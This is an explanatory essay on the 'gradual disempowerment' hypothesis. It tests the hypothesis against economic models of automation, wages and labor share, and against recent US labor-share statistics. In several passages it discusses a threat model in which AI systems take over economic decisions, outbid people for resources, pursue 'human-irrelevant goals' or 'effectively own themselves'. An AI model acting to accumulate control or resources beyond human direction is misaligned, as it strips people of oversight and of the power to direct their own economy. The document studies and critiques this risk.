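# Gradual disempowerment and the economics of automation and growth

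## What does gradual disempowerment claim about the economy?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence gradually takes over their work and decisions, without any sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the hypothesis in January 2025. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for that July's International Conference on Machine Learning, restated the argument.

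The economic part of the argument begins with human labor earning a vanishing share of income, which economists have already modeled. In Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed*, AI can do all economically valuable work, output grows with compute (the computing resources that run AI systems), and labor's share of national income converges to zero. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages collapse once machines can perform every task that people perform. These results concern incomes, which leaves open whether gradual disempowerment is the same forecast or includes something that a model of wages and output can't show. Answering that requires a few economic concepts, which a small invented economy can illustrate.

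### An island that grows grain

An imaginary island has 100 workers, a stock of machines and a single product, grain. Each year the islanders harvest 1,000 sacks, after subtracting the seed they use up. Those sacks are the island's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces minus the inputs that go into producing it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), which compiles the American figure, describes three ways to measure GDP. The disempowerment argument draws on two of them, adding up what final buyers spend and adding up the incomes that production generates.

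Counting by spending splits the harvest into 700 sacks that the islanders eat, which is consumption, and 300 that they turn into new machines, which is investment. (A real country also has government purchases, and exports minus imports.) Counting by income splits the same harvest into 600 sacks for the workers, at 6 each, and 400 for the owners of the machines. So the labor share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* also calculates the labor share by dividing pay by output. Consumption and labor income need not move together, because machine owners also eat and workers can save.

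Suppose that one more worker, with the same land and machines, would raise the harvest by 6 sacks. Economists call this increase the marginal product of labor. If the wage were 5 sacks, a farmer would gain a sack by hiring another worker, so farmers would compete for workers and bid the wage up. If the wage were 7, she would lose a sack on the last worker and let him go. Competition between farmers therefore pushes the wage toward the marginal product, which is 6 sacks here. A real wage is a wage measured in goods, as it is in this example.

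Now the islanders double their stock of machines. What this does for workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ: the percentage by which farmers raise the number of machines per worker when wages rise by one percent relative to the rent on a machine. When σ is below one, machines and workers are gross complements, and a farmer with many machines badly needs hands to run them. When it is above one they are gross substitutes. The standard formula with a constant elasticity, fitted to the island, is

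$$Y = 1000\left[0.4\,k^{\rho} + 0.6\,\ell^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $Y$ is the harvest, and $k$ and $\ell$ are the machines and workers as multiples of the starting number. Labor's share is the second term in the brackets divided by the whole bracket. Doubling the machines means setting $k=2$ and leaving $\ell=1$. (At σ = 1 the formula holds as a limit.)

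| Case | Harvest (sacks) | Labor share | Real wage (sacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 1,000 | 60% | 6.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1,250 | 75% | 9.4 |
| σ = 1 | 1,320 | 60% | 7.9 |
| σ = 2 | 1,359 | 51% | 7.0 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1,400 | 43% | 6.0 |

Labor's share can fall without wages falling, as the last two columns show. At σ = 2, labor's share falls while every worker gets richer. With perfect substitutes, the wage stays at 6 sacks even if the islanders go on to ten times the original number of machines, which raises the harvest to 4,600 sacks and cuts labor's share to 13 percent.

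The wage would fall if someone invented a machine that does a worker's entire job and it became plentiful enough to rent for 2 sacks a year. No farmer would then pay a worker more than 2 sacks a year.

The economist Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most empirical estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are well below one. This is why capital has not taken over labor's income as it has accumulated. The disempowerment argument therefore depends on AI being a different kind of capital, one that takes over workers' tasks, whereas earlier machines mostly helped workers do them.

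### People as buyers and as workers

In their section "Misaligned Economy", Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system, whether an economy or a piece of software, satisfies what people want. They begin by claiming that today's economy is fairly well aligned in this sense because it depends on people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses two statistics to argue that the economy is mainly people producing things for other people. Consumer spending in the United States is fairly stable at around 70 percent of GDP, and payment for labor, according to the paper, has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century.

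Both numbers simplify the data a little. Consumer spending was 67.9 percent of GDP in 2024 but close to 60 percent through most of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The labor series that the paper cites, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, begins only in 1950, so it can't support a claim about a century. It put labor's share at 56.8 percent in 2023. That share also depends heavily on what counts as labor income. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, the Tax Foundation finds that employee compensation made up 50.4 cents of each dollar of US income in the second quarter of 2026, and warns against attributing all the rest to capital. These details don't weaken the argument much, since it requires only that both shares be large.

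The 70 percent consumption share measures only how much of production households buy for themselves. People also direct much of the rest as managers, investors and civil servants, so the figure understates human influence on the economy today, and a fall in it would not prove that this influence had gone. In 1944, consumer spending fell to 48.4 percent of US GDP because the government was buying for a war, but officials were steering the economy heavily.

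The paper uses a cup of coffee as its example. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas maintain a long supply chain, mostly out of self-interest. She can afford it mainly because she too can do work that somebody will pay for. Her money helps pay the barista, who spends his wages on other things people want. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this picture leaves out monopolies, externalities and state intervention.

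People also steer the economy on purpose. They boycott companies, go on strike, buy according to their values, avoid working in some industries and give to charity. The paper treats these acts as real but secondary, since most steering happens unintentionally, through ordinary purchases and work. Markets also meet demand regardless of whether it is moral. The paper gives the example of human trafficking, which survives because there is demand for it. Production stays broadly useful to people because people hold the money and do the work.

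For most households the money comes from the work. This is why a single technology could weaken people on both sides of the market.

### How AI would displace the worker, then the buyer

Kulveit and colleagues write that earlier machines either made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and washing clothes. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. AI systems increasingly do both. They base this contrast on a 2018 chapter by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who described "worker-replacing" technological change. If machines can do nearly any cognitive task better or more cheaply than people, displaced workers can no longer move up to harder tasks, as they usually have.

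"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that if AI labor replaces human labor, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and households will lose purchasing power "without unprecedented changes in redistribution." The claim depends heavily on that condition. Whether workers can buy more or less than before also depends on how fast output grows and who owns the machines. On the island, suppose the harvest grows from 1,000 sacks to 6,000 while labor's share falls from 60 percent to 10. Workers still earn 600 sacks between them, as before.

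Kulveit and colleagues treat the transfer of decisions to AI systems as separate from the loss of income. Companies may let AI systems choose whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use, and consumers may let them choose products. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, imagines a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. The directors keep all their legal powers and have become richer by delegating, but they can no longer use those powers without unacceptable financial losses.

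Why would firms and investors go down this road? The paper gives four pressures.

Competition is the most obvious pressure to replace people with AI. A firm whose AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment and supply will outcompete one that insists on human sign-off, and the cautious firm may go out of business. Competition therefore pushes firms to reduce human authority as well as human labor, because a manager's review is also an expense.

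AI systems are also easier to scale than human workers. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing resources, run it around the clock anywhere in the world, and retrain it quickly for a new task. Investors who see this will put their capital into firms that can grow without hiring.

Gaps in governance also favor AI over human workers. Human employment is subject to minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems face few equivalents. On the island, if a payroll tax adds 1.5 sacks to a 6-sack wage, a worker costs 7.5 sacks, so a farmer will choose a machine that does the same job for 7, even though the worker is cheaper before tax. This is the easiest of the four pressures for a legislature to change.

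*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the last pressure anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to be automated, students have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it. Money goes into AI development instead, the supply of skilled people shrinks, and automation arrives sooner than it would have otherwise. The loss of skills also makes automation harder to reverse, because a country that stopped training engineers twenty years ago can't quickly return to human engineering.

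These pressures explain why people would adopt capable AI, but they don't show that AI will be capable enough or that adoption will be complete. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the Substack writer jesswhittles reads the economic section as a chain of steps from job loss to loss of control and identifies some of its assumptions: that AI systems come to do most cognitive tasks better than people, that firms automate a large majority of valuable work, and that people fail to keep some high-level control over the systems. The last assumption seems the most disputable. Kulveit and colleagues defend it by arguing that AI labor will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Others expect advanced AI to help people with this sort of problem, which 80,000 Hours lists as one reason to think the risk is less pressing.

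### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper describes two possible outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as before or grow richer, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Labor's share of income falls toward zero, and people live on returns from capital they own, government transfers or a universal basic income. Suppose the island's harvest grows tenfold, to 10,000 sacks, and its people consume 1,400. They eat twice as much as before, but their consumption has fallen from 70 percent of the economy to 14 percent.

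"Gradual Disempowerment" is concerned with the other 86 percent. In the extreme case, it says, nearly all economic activity might go into AI operations, including "human-incomprehensible calculations directed toward human-irrelevant goals", and GDP would be very high. The paper counts this outcome as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward ends of its own choosing.

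Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer meet their basic needs, even though the economy as a whole is rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

One way people could lose out is if AI systems outbid them for scarce things such as land, energy and raw materials. Cheaper cognition does not create more land. A household whose income triples while the price of food rises fivefold can buy only 60 percent as much food as before, and it will be worse off in the way that matters most even if its entertainment is free. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts this kind of mixture, with plenty of virtual worlds and pleasurable drugs but some necessities out of reach.

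If human customers make up an ever smaller part of the market, firms may also stop maintaining the supply chains that only those customers need. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that this will happen unevenly, starting with rising prices for goods that use a lot of resources.

The remaining route is that financial markets and supply systems become too fast and complicated for people to take part in at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison fits poorly under this heading, because such cattle have their basic needs met, after a fashion. They have no say, but that is also the mark of relative disempowerment, so this route leads to deprivation only if the systems also stop providing for people.

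Kulveit and colleagues note that much of the existing debate is about a small group of people gaining power at everyone else's expense. They add the possibility that the power people lose passes to AI systems themselves, and suggest that some systems "may even effectively own themselves". But when they write about AI systems commanding resources in the economic section, they don't say whether they mainly mean systems that own a fund or systems that manage one for human shareholders. If a system only manages the fund, the shareholders can, at least in theory, take the money back and spend it.

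### Six claims

The argument is easier to test in pieces.

1. Labor's share of income falls toward zero.
2. Household purchasing power falls with it. This has a weak form, in which households command a smaller fraction of output, and a strong form, in which they can buy less than before.
3. Decisions about hiring, investment and purchasing pass from people to AI systems.
4. Production turns away from what people want and toward AI operations.
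5. Necessities may become unaffordable, even in a rich economy.
6. The loss is hard to reverse.

Claims 1, 2 and 5 are economic predictions about shares, incomes and prices, so we can check whether they follow from a model with stated assumptions about technology and ownership. Claim 3 is about control. National accounts do not record who made a decision, which is one reason the authors want new measures alongside the labor share. Claim 4 is only partly an economic prediction. Statisticians can observe what an economy produces, but a giant data center counts as a turn away from human wants only if no person wanted either the data center or what it would later make possible.

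Claim 6 is also about control, and it relies least on economics. Apart from the decay of human skills, the economic section gives little reason to think the loss would be permanent. The support comes mainly from other parts of the paper, which argue that companies can turn economic power into favorable policy and that a state funded by revenue from AI has less reason to heed its citizens. The paper adds that past societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on human labor, a limit that an automated economy would not have.

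The claims also depend on one another less than they seem to in the narrative. Labor's share of income can fall to zero while households stay rich, if households own the machines. Decisions can pass to AI systems while wages are still high, as with the board that is afraid to overrule its software. Relative disempowerment requires claim 1, the weak form of claim 2, and claims 3 and 4. Absolute disempowerment requires claim 5 and, at least when household income is measured in food and shelter, the strong form of claim 2.

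Kulveit and colleagues describe their paper as generalizing earlier work that looked at the economy or culture in isolation, and they name Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter as a source on the economic side. Claims 1 and 5 draw heavily on that chapter. Claim 5 follows its discussion of a possible return to Malthusian conditions, in which AI multiplies so fast that competition prices people out of necessities and may leave them too weak to defend their property rights.

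The paper also credits Korinek and Suh, whose simulations inspired its only chart of wages. In the chart, machines take over every task within a fixed time, and wages rise for a while, then collapse shortly before the last task is automated. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that this is only one of several scenarios in the original. In another, the supply of harder tasks never runs out, and wages keep rising. Korinek and Suh also assume a single representative household that owns all the capital and labor. When wages collapse in their model, the household's income still equals the economy's entire output, so claim 2 does not follow from claim 1 there, in either form. Getting from claim 1 to claim 2 requires an assumption about who owns the machines.

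## When does automating tasks raise wages, and when does it lower them?

On the island, extra machines could raise wages while lowering labor's share. Automation can do the same if it raises output enough. The average wage equals labor's share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60 percent to 50, the wage still rises as long as output per worker grows by more than a fifth. Whether it grows that much depends on the technology. Economists mostly study this with task-based models, in which production consists of many tasks and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

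### Why firms buy the machine

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1998) used an early model of this kind to explain why some countries stay so much poorer than others. In the model, new machines save labor but require more capital, and only countries with high productivity adopt them. Where wages are low, workers cost less than the machines, so firms don't mechanize, and these countries fall further behind the rich ones that do.

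*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) revisits the 1998 model, in which mechanization reduces demand for labor in the tasks that machines take over but raises it in the remaining tasks, because people there now work alongside more capital. Wages rise, which makes further mechanization profitable.

They also list two shortcomings of the model. It leaves no room for the Solow residual, which is the part of growth that extra capital and labor can't explain. And labor's share of output goes to zero in the long run, whereas economists have usually found it fairly stable at around two thirds. The second shortcoming is the interesting one for the disempowerment argument, because wages in this 1998 model keep rising even as labor's share goes to zero, so claim 1 comes true but the strong form of claim 2 doesn't.

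Zeira's model did not specify which tasks machines could take. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and dealing with other people. In American data from 1960 to 1998, they found that computerization was associated with less routine work and more non-routine cognitive work. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so they can do some tasks whose rules nobody can write down.

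### Two effects on the wage

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed these ideas into a general framework in a series of papers from 2018 onward. In the simplest version, all tasks lie on a line from 0 to 1, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do every task below a threshold $I$, and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, every task receives the same share of spending whatever it costs, so labor's share is simply $1-I$. With $L$ workers and output $Y$, the wage is

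$$w = (1-I)\,\frac{Y}{L}$$

Now an invention moves the threshold up slightly, while the number of workers and the stock of machines stay the same. The wage changes by

$$\frac{d\ln w}{dI} = \ln\frac{c_L}{c_M} - \frac{1}{1-I}$$

where $c_L$ is the cost of having people do the task at the threshold and $c_M$ is the cost of having machines do it.

The first term is the productivity effect. Doing one task more cheaply raises output, which raises the demand for labor in every task that people still do. The second term is the displacement effect. Displaced workers have to crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers what each of them can earn.

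In this version, labor's share falls whatever the machine costs, but the wage falls only if the cost saving is too small. For the wage not to fall, the machine has to cost less than about a fifth of what the worker costs when labor's share is 60 percent, and less than one percent when labor's share is 20 percent. So with a given stock of machines, later automation is much more likely to lower wages than earlier automation.

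How far labor's share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is assumed here to be one. If tasks are instead gross complements, with an elasticity below one, spending moves toward the tasks that stay expensive, and labor's share falls less.

In a survey of the evidence, Restrepo finds wide qualitative support for the displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from people. This alone does not determine which of the two effects is larger.

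### A good weeding machine and a mediocre one

Suppose growing the island's grain takes ten tasks, each a tenth of the cost. People do six and machines do four, so labor's share is 60 percent and the wage is 6 sacks, as before. Then someone invents a weeding machine.

The 17 or so people who used to weed now spread across the five remaining human tasks, and the island's machines are spread across five tasks instead of four. Labor's share of the harvest falls to 50 percent no matter how well the weeding machine works, so the wage rises only if the harvest exceeds 1,200 sacks.

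A very good machine lets the islanders do ten times as much weeding, and each unit costs 87 percent less. The harvest grows to 1,261 sacks, and the wage rises to 6.3. A mediocre machine lets them do only 1.5 times as much weeding, and each unit costs 30 percent less. The harvest grows to 1,043 sacks, but the wage falls to 5.2. Farmers still use the mediocre machine because it is cheaper than a human weeder even at the lower wage.

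| Case | Harvest (sacks) | Labor share | Real wage (sacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 1,000 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Good machine (cost down 87%) | 1,261 | 50% | 6.3 |
| Mediocre machine (cost down 30%) | 1,043 | 50% | 5.2 |
| Mediocre machine, 70% more capital | 1,361 | 50% | 6.8 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so" automation. Their examples include supermarket self-checkout machines and automated telephone customer service, which replace people without being much cheaper or better. Less impressive machines can therefore be more dangerous for wages than more impressive ones.

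The last row of the table shows how much the wage depends on the supply of capital. The mediocre machine raises the rent on machines by about 30 percent, because machines are now used for more tasks. This gives the islanders a reason to build more of them. If they keep building until the rent returns to its original level, they will have 70 percent more machines, and the wage will be 6.8 sacks, higher than before the invention.

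Nakamura and Zeira's model has no painful stage because the country can borrow any amount at a fixed world interest rate, so every machine that firms choose to adopt raises the wage. A real economy has to save or borrow to build machines, and building them may require land and energy whose supply grows slowly, so workers may wait a long time for the gain. Even if the average wage rises, the weeder who can't do any of the other five tasks may never recover.

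### A theorem about falling shares and rising wages

The island's results depend on its particular formula. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a more general result. They assume a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Output per worker then depends only on capital per worker, $k$, and on the technology in use, which they index by labor's share, $\lambda$:

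$$w = \lambda\, y(k,\lambda)$$

The wage is the labor share times output per worker. Automation lowers the labor share and may raise output per worker. For any given amount of capital per worker, some labor share produces the highest possible wage. As long as the actual share is above that level, automation can lower the share and raise the wage. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the wage-maximizing share is well below today's, or even that it is below 100 percent.

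With a fixed amount of capital per worker, the wage is zero if labor's share of income is zero. Automation that raises wages at first must therefore eventually lower them if it continues until labor's share reaches zero. In Zeira's model, wages avoid this fall because capital per worker keeps growing as labor's share shrinks.

Autor and Kausik then estimate that labor's share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve industrialized countries they study. For the United States, they estimate that a one percent fall in labor's share (from 60 percent to 59.4, for example) would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly after 1995, which by their estimate held wages back.

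These estimates deserve much less weight than the theorem. They are calculated from a fitted production function, not from observed changes in wages after firms automated something. Their sign can also depend on the unit used to measure capital, which can't be true of a real effect of automation. In the simplest case of the formula, a one percent fall in labor's share raises output by $\lambda \ln k$ percent, where $k$ is dollars of capital per hour worked. With 200 dollars of capital and a labor share of 60 percent, output rises by 3.2 percent and the wage by 2.2 percent. If the same capital is recorded as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm becomes negative, and the formula gives a fall of 1 percent in output and 2 percent in the wage.

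The assumption of competition also matters. If labor's share falls because firms have gained market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall directly, without any offsetting gain in output. A falling share in the national accounts may come from better machines or from weaker competition, and workers fare very differently in the two cases. They also warn that, even if wages rise, a falling share will concentrate income unless workers own much of the capital. They cite mineral-rich autocracies as a bad precedent and Norway, with its public oil fund, as a better one.

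### How Acemoglu got such a small number

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gave what became the standard pessimistic forecast of AI's effect on productivity. In the task framework, when changes are small, the gain in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of capital and labor) equals the share of GDP in the tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks.

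Acemoglu took the first input from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks. A study by Svanberg and colleagues suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. For the saving, he averaged the results of two experiments with early AI assistants, one on writing and one on customer support, and got 27 percent of labor costs. Since labor is only a little over half of the cost of a task, the total saving was about 14 percent. The result is

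$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percent a year.

All three inputs reflect the technology of the early 2020s. The 23 percent came from research on computer vision, which Acemoglu applied to AI in general. The two experiments measured how much chatbots helped people with short tasks, so they could not have measured the savings when AI systems complete long software tasks by themselves, as they now do. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would have added if it had spread slowly and never improved.

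*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that the calculation leaves out the channels through which AI would matter most. For instance, Acemoglu set aside the possibility that AI would transform scientific research because he thought it unlikely to have large effects within ten years.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* reran the calculation in September 2025 with more occupations and newer evidence on cost savings. It counted a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. By that definition, AI could substantially affect about 40 percent of GDP. The paper projected that AI would raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's figure but still small.

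The result is very sensitive to these inputs. If AI could affect half of all tasks, and firms automated half of those at half the cost, the gain would be 12.5 percent over a decade, or about 1.2 percent a year. Nobody has measured those values, but they are no longer far-fetched.

The multiplication is also inaccurate when savings are large. For the mediocre weeding machine, it gives harvest growth of 3 percent, close to the actual 4.3 percent. For the good machine, it gives 9 percent, but the harvest actually grows by 26 percent because the islanders respond to the large saving by doing far more weeding.

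A small productivity effect is not good news for workers, either. If AI takes over a task and saves only 14 percent of its cost, that is so-so automation. On the island with its existing machines, the saving would have to be roughly 80 percent to raise wages. Better AI would raise output more per task it took over, but it would also take over more tasks.

### Where new work comes from

Acemoglu and Restrepo add a third effect, reinstatement, which happens when someone invents a new task that people do better than machines. Suppose that after the mediocre weeding machine arrives, an islander works out how to breed better seed by hand, and this new work replaces one of the machines' tasks. People again do six tasks out of ten, so labor's share returns to 60 percent. Even if the harvest stays at 1,043 sacks, the wage rises from 5.2 sacks to 6.3.

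Reinstatement has been large in the past. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that occupations with new job titles accounted for about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2010. But reinstatement has not always kept up with displacement. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. Over the following thirty years, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent.

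The 2018 paper describes a mechanism that could help new tasks keep pace with automation. When automation makes labor cheap relative to machines, inventors can earn more by devising new uses for labor and less by automating the next task. Under some conditions, this brings the economy back to a stable labor share. Nakamura and Zeira are more optimistic, finding that unemployment caused by automation shrinks toward zero. In their model, firms automate only if wages are high, and wages are high enough only if new human tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones. Each round of automation therefore displaces a smaller fraction of workers.

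These results seriously weaken any argument that goes straight from "AI will automate many tasks" to claim 1. People made the same inference about earlier machines and were wrong. But the results depend partly on assumptions about technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people's advantage over machines is greatest in the newest and most complex tasks. In their model, people also get new tasks first because nobody has yet built a machine for them. These assumptions were reasonable when each machine did one job and an engineer needed years to design the next one. If an AI system can learn a new task faster than a person can, people may never do that task. Kulveit and colleagues have this in mind when they write that displaced workers will have no harder tasks to move up to.

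Nakamura and Zeira's model requires that labor's share doesn't go to zero, which they acknowledge is "actually an assumption on the future". The assumption holds only if the capital needed for the machines that do each further task rises without limit, and fast enough. That is plausible for specialized equipment, but much less so for a general AI system that can do the thousandth task for about the same cost as the 999th.

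Historical evidence can't settle whether people will keep an advantage in new tasks, because it all comes from machines narrower than the AI in question. Defenders of reinstatement have to give a reason why people would keep one, such as customers who insist on dealing with a person. Those who predict disempowerment need evidence that AI will take on new tasks as readily as old ones, and cheaply enough that firms won't hire people for them.

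The framework is also of very little use for assessing claim 3, because it has no variable for whether a person still makes the decisions. The wage equation treats a manager's decision about whom to hire as just another task, like weeding. If an AI system makes that decision more cheaply, the model records only a cost saving and a displaced manager.

Acemoglu's 2024 paper discusses new tasks that raise GDP while making people worse off, such as designing manipulative advertising. Such tasks can restore labor's share of income while moving production away from what people want, so reinstatement is a reply to claim 1 but not to claim 4.

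## What has happened to wages and labor's share so far?

Two official measures of American workers' share of income are now at or close to their lowest levels on record. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes from production, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share was 49.5 percent in 1929, the first year on record, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), so the article is slightly wrong to say that 2026 could be the first year below 50 percent since records began. The share has fallen quickly in recent years, from 53.0 percent in 2021 to 50.9 percent in 2025, according to the 2026 update of the same series.

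The other measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that it peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960. It was still 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives the share as an index, which fell another 0.7 percent and was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier.

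Kulveit and colleagues' claim that labor's share has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century poorly describes the recent United States. Autor and Kausik report a fall from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, citing Bureau of Labor Statistics data. But 67.8 percent is higher than the quarterly business series has ever been, so it probably comes from a different series, and their chart uses the Penn World Table, an international database. The share fell in all these sources, but subtracting today's 52.8 percent from their 67.8 percent would greatly overstate the decline.

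### Why the measures disagree

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures differ most in how they treat people who work for themselves. If a baker earns $80,000 from her own shop, some of that is payment for her work and some is a return on her ovens. The BEA series counts only employees' pay, so it leaves out all $80,000. The BLS assumes that she earns the same per hour as employees in her sector and counts that amount as labor income. The BEA's 49.5 percent for 1929 is not directly comparable with its 49.6 percent today, because far more Americans then worked for themselves, on farms and in shops, and the series left out their labor income.

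The measures also cover different parts of the economy. Nonfarm businesses produced only about 76 percent of GDP in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), although Crosby calls the business figure a share of GDP. The business figure excludes government, whose output statisticians value largely by what it pays its staff, so labor's share comes out lower. It also excludes owner-occupied housing, for which national accounts treat homeowners as paying rent to themselves. Almost none of this large income goes to workers, so excluding it raises labor's share.

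| Measure | Self-employed | Coverage | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay in gross domestic income | Left out | Whole economy | 49.6% (Q3 2026) |
| Labor share, nonfarm business | Estimated | About 76% of GDP | 52.8% (Q2 2026) |
| Labor share of GDP, Penn World Table | Estimated | Whole economy | 56.8% (2023) |

All three are shares of gross income, before subtracting depreciation, the wear and obsolescence of equipment and buildings. Suppose an economy earns 100, pays 60 in wages and needs 15 to replace worn-out equipment. Labor gets 60 percent of gross income but 70.6 percent of net income, the 85 left after depreciation. If firms then switch to equipment that goes out of date sooner, depreciation might rise to 20 while wages fall to 58. Labor's gross share would fall to 58 percent, but its net share would rise to 72.5 percent. This could matter a lot for AI, because computer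 chips become obsolete much faster than factories.

The business measure is probably the most useful of the three for testing claim 1, that labor's share falls toward zero. It is up to date, and it changes little when people move from self-employment into jobs.

### Pay has risen more slowly than productivity

Labor's share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the dollar value of output per hour. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in the American business sector rose by 20.2 percent and real hourly pay by 9.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The fall in labor's share accounts for roughly 70 percent of that gap. The rest arose because consumer prices, which determine what pay can buy, rose faster than the prices businesses received for their output.

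Labor's share therefore fell over those years while the average worker got richer, as can happen in the task-based models. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, however, real hourly pay in nonfarm business fell by 0.1 percent even though productivity grew by 2.2 percent. Hourly pay rose by 3.7 percent before inflation, but consumer prices rose slightly faster.

Labor's share fell to a record low in the second quarter, but nearly all of the fall came from a jump in the price of output, so it is weaker evidence of automation than it appears. In the Bureau's preliminary figures, that price rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent, while hourly pay grew at 2.7 percent and output per hour at 1.4 percent. If automation were replacing workers on a large scale, one would expect rapid productivity growth instead. A single quarter is noisy, but productivity growth has also been unremarkable over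 a longer period. It has averaged 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle and the same as the average since 1947.

### Rival explanations for the long decline

Economists have several explanations for why labor's share fell before generative AI existed.

Karabarbounis and Neiman, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), attributed about half of the worldwide decline in labor's share to the falling price of equipment, especially computers. Their result requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one, but most estimates are below one. When the elasticity is below one, cheaper machines raise labor's share, as they did on the island. In task-based models, the displacement effect can lower labor's share whatever the elasticity is, because machines take over tasks from workers.

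Market concentration could lower labor's share even if no workers are replaced. Autor, Dorn and colleagues found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that sales had shifted toward very productive firms that spend relatively little of their revenue on wages. This shift accounted for most of the decline, and labor's share at the typical firm changed much less. Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) separated payments for the use of capital from pure profit, which is what remains after a firm has paid for labor and capital. He found that capital's share had fallen along with labor's, while pure profit's share had grown. This doesn't fit easily with a simple account in which automation shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, because payments for the use of capital should then have risen.

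Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), found that the leading potential explanation for the decline was offshoring, in which American firms move the labor-intensive parts of production abroad. They found only limited support for explanations based on machines or weaker unions. Autor and Kausik also list demographic change among the candidates.

Some of the decline in labor's share may come from the way statisticians measure it. Elsby and colleagues traced about a third of the published decline to the method of estimating self-employed people's labor income. In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng found that a change in accounting explains the entire long-run decline in the United States. National accountants used to treat spending on software and research as an ordinary business expense.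 They now treat it as investment, which adds to measured income, and they assign the added income to capital.

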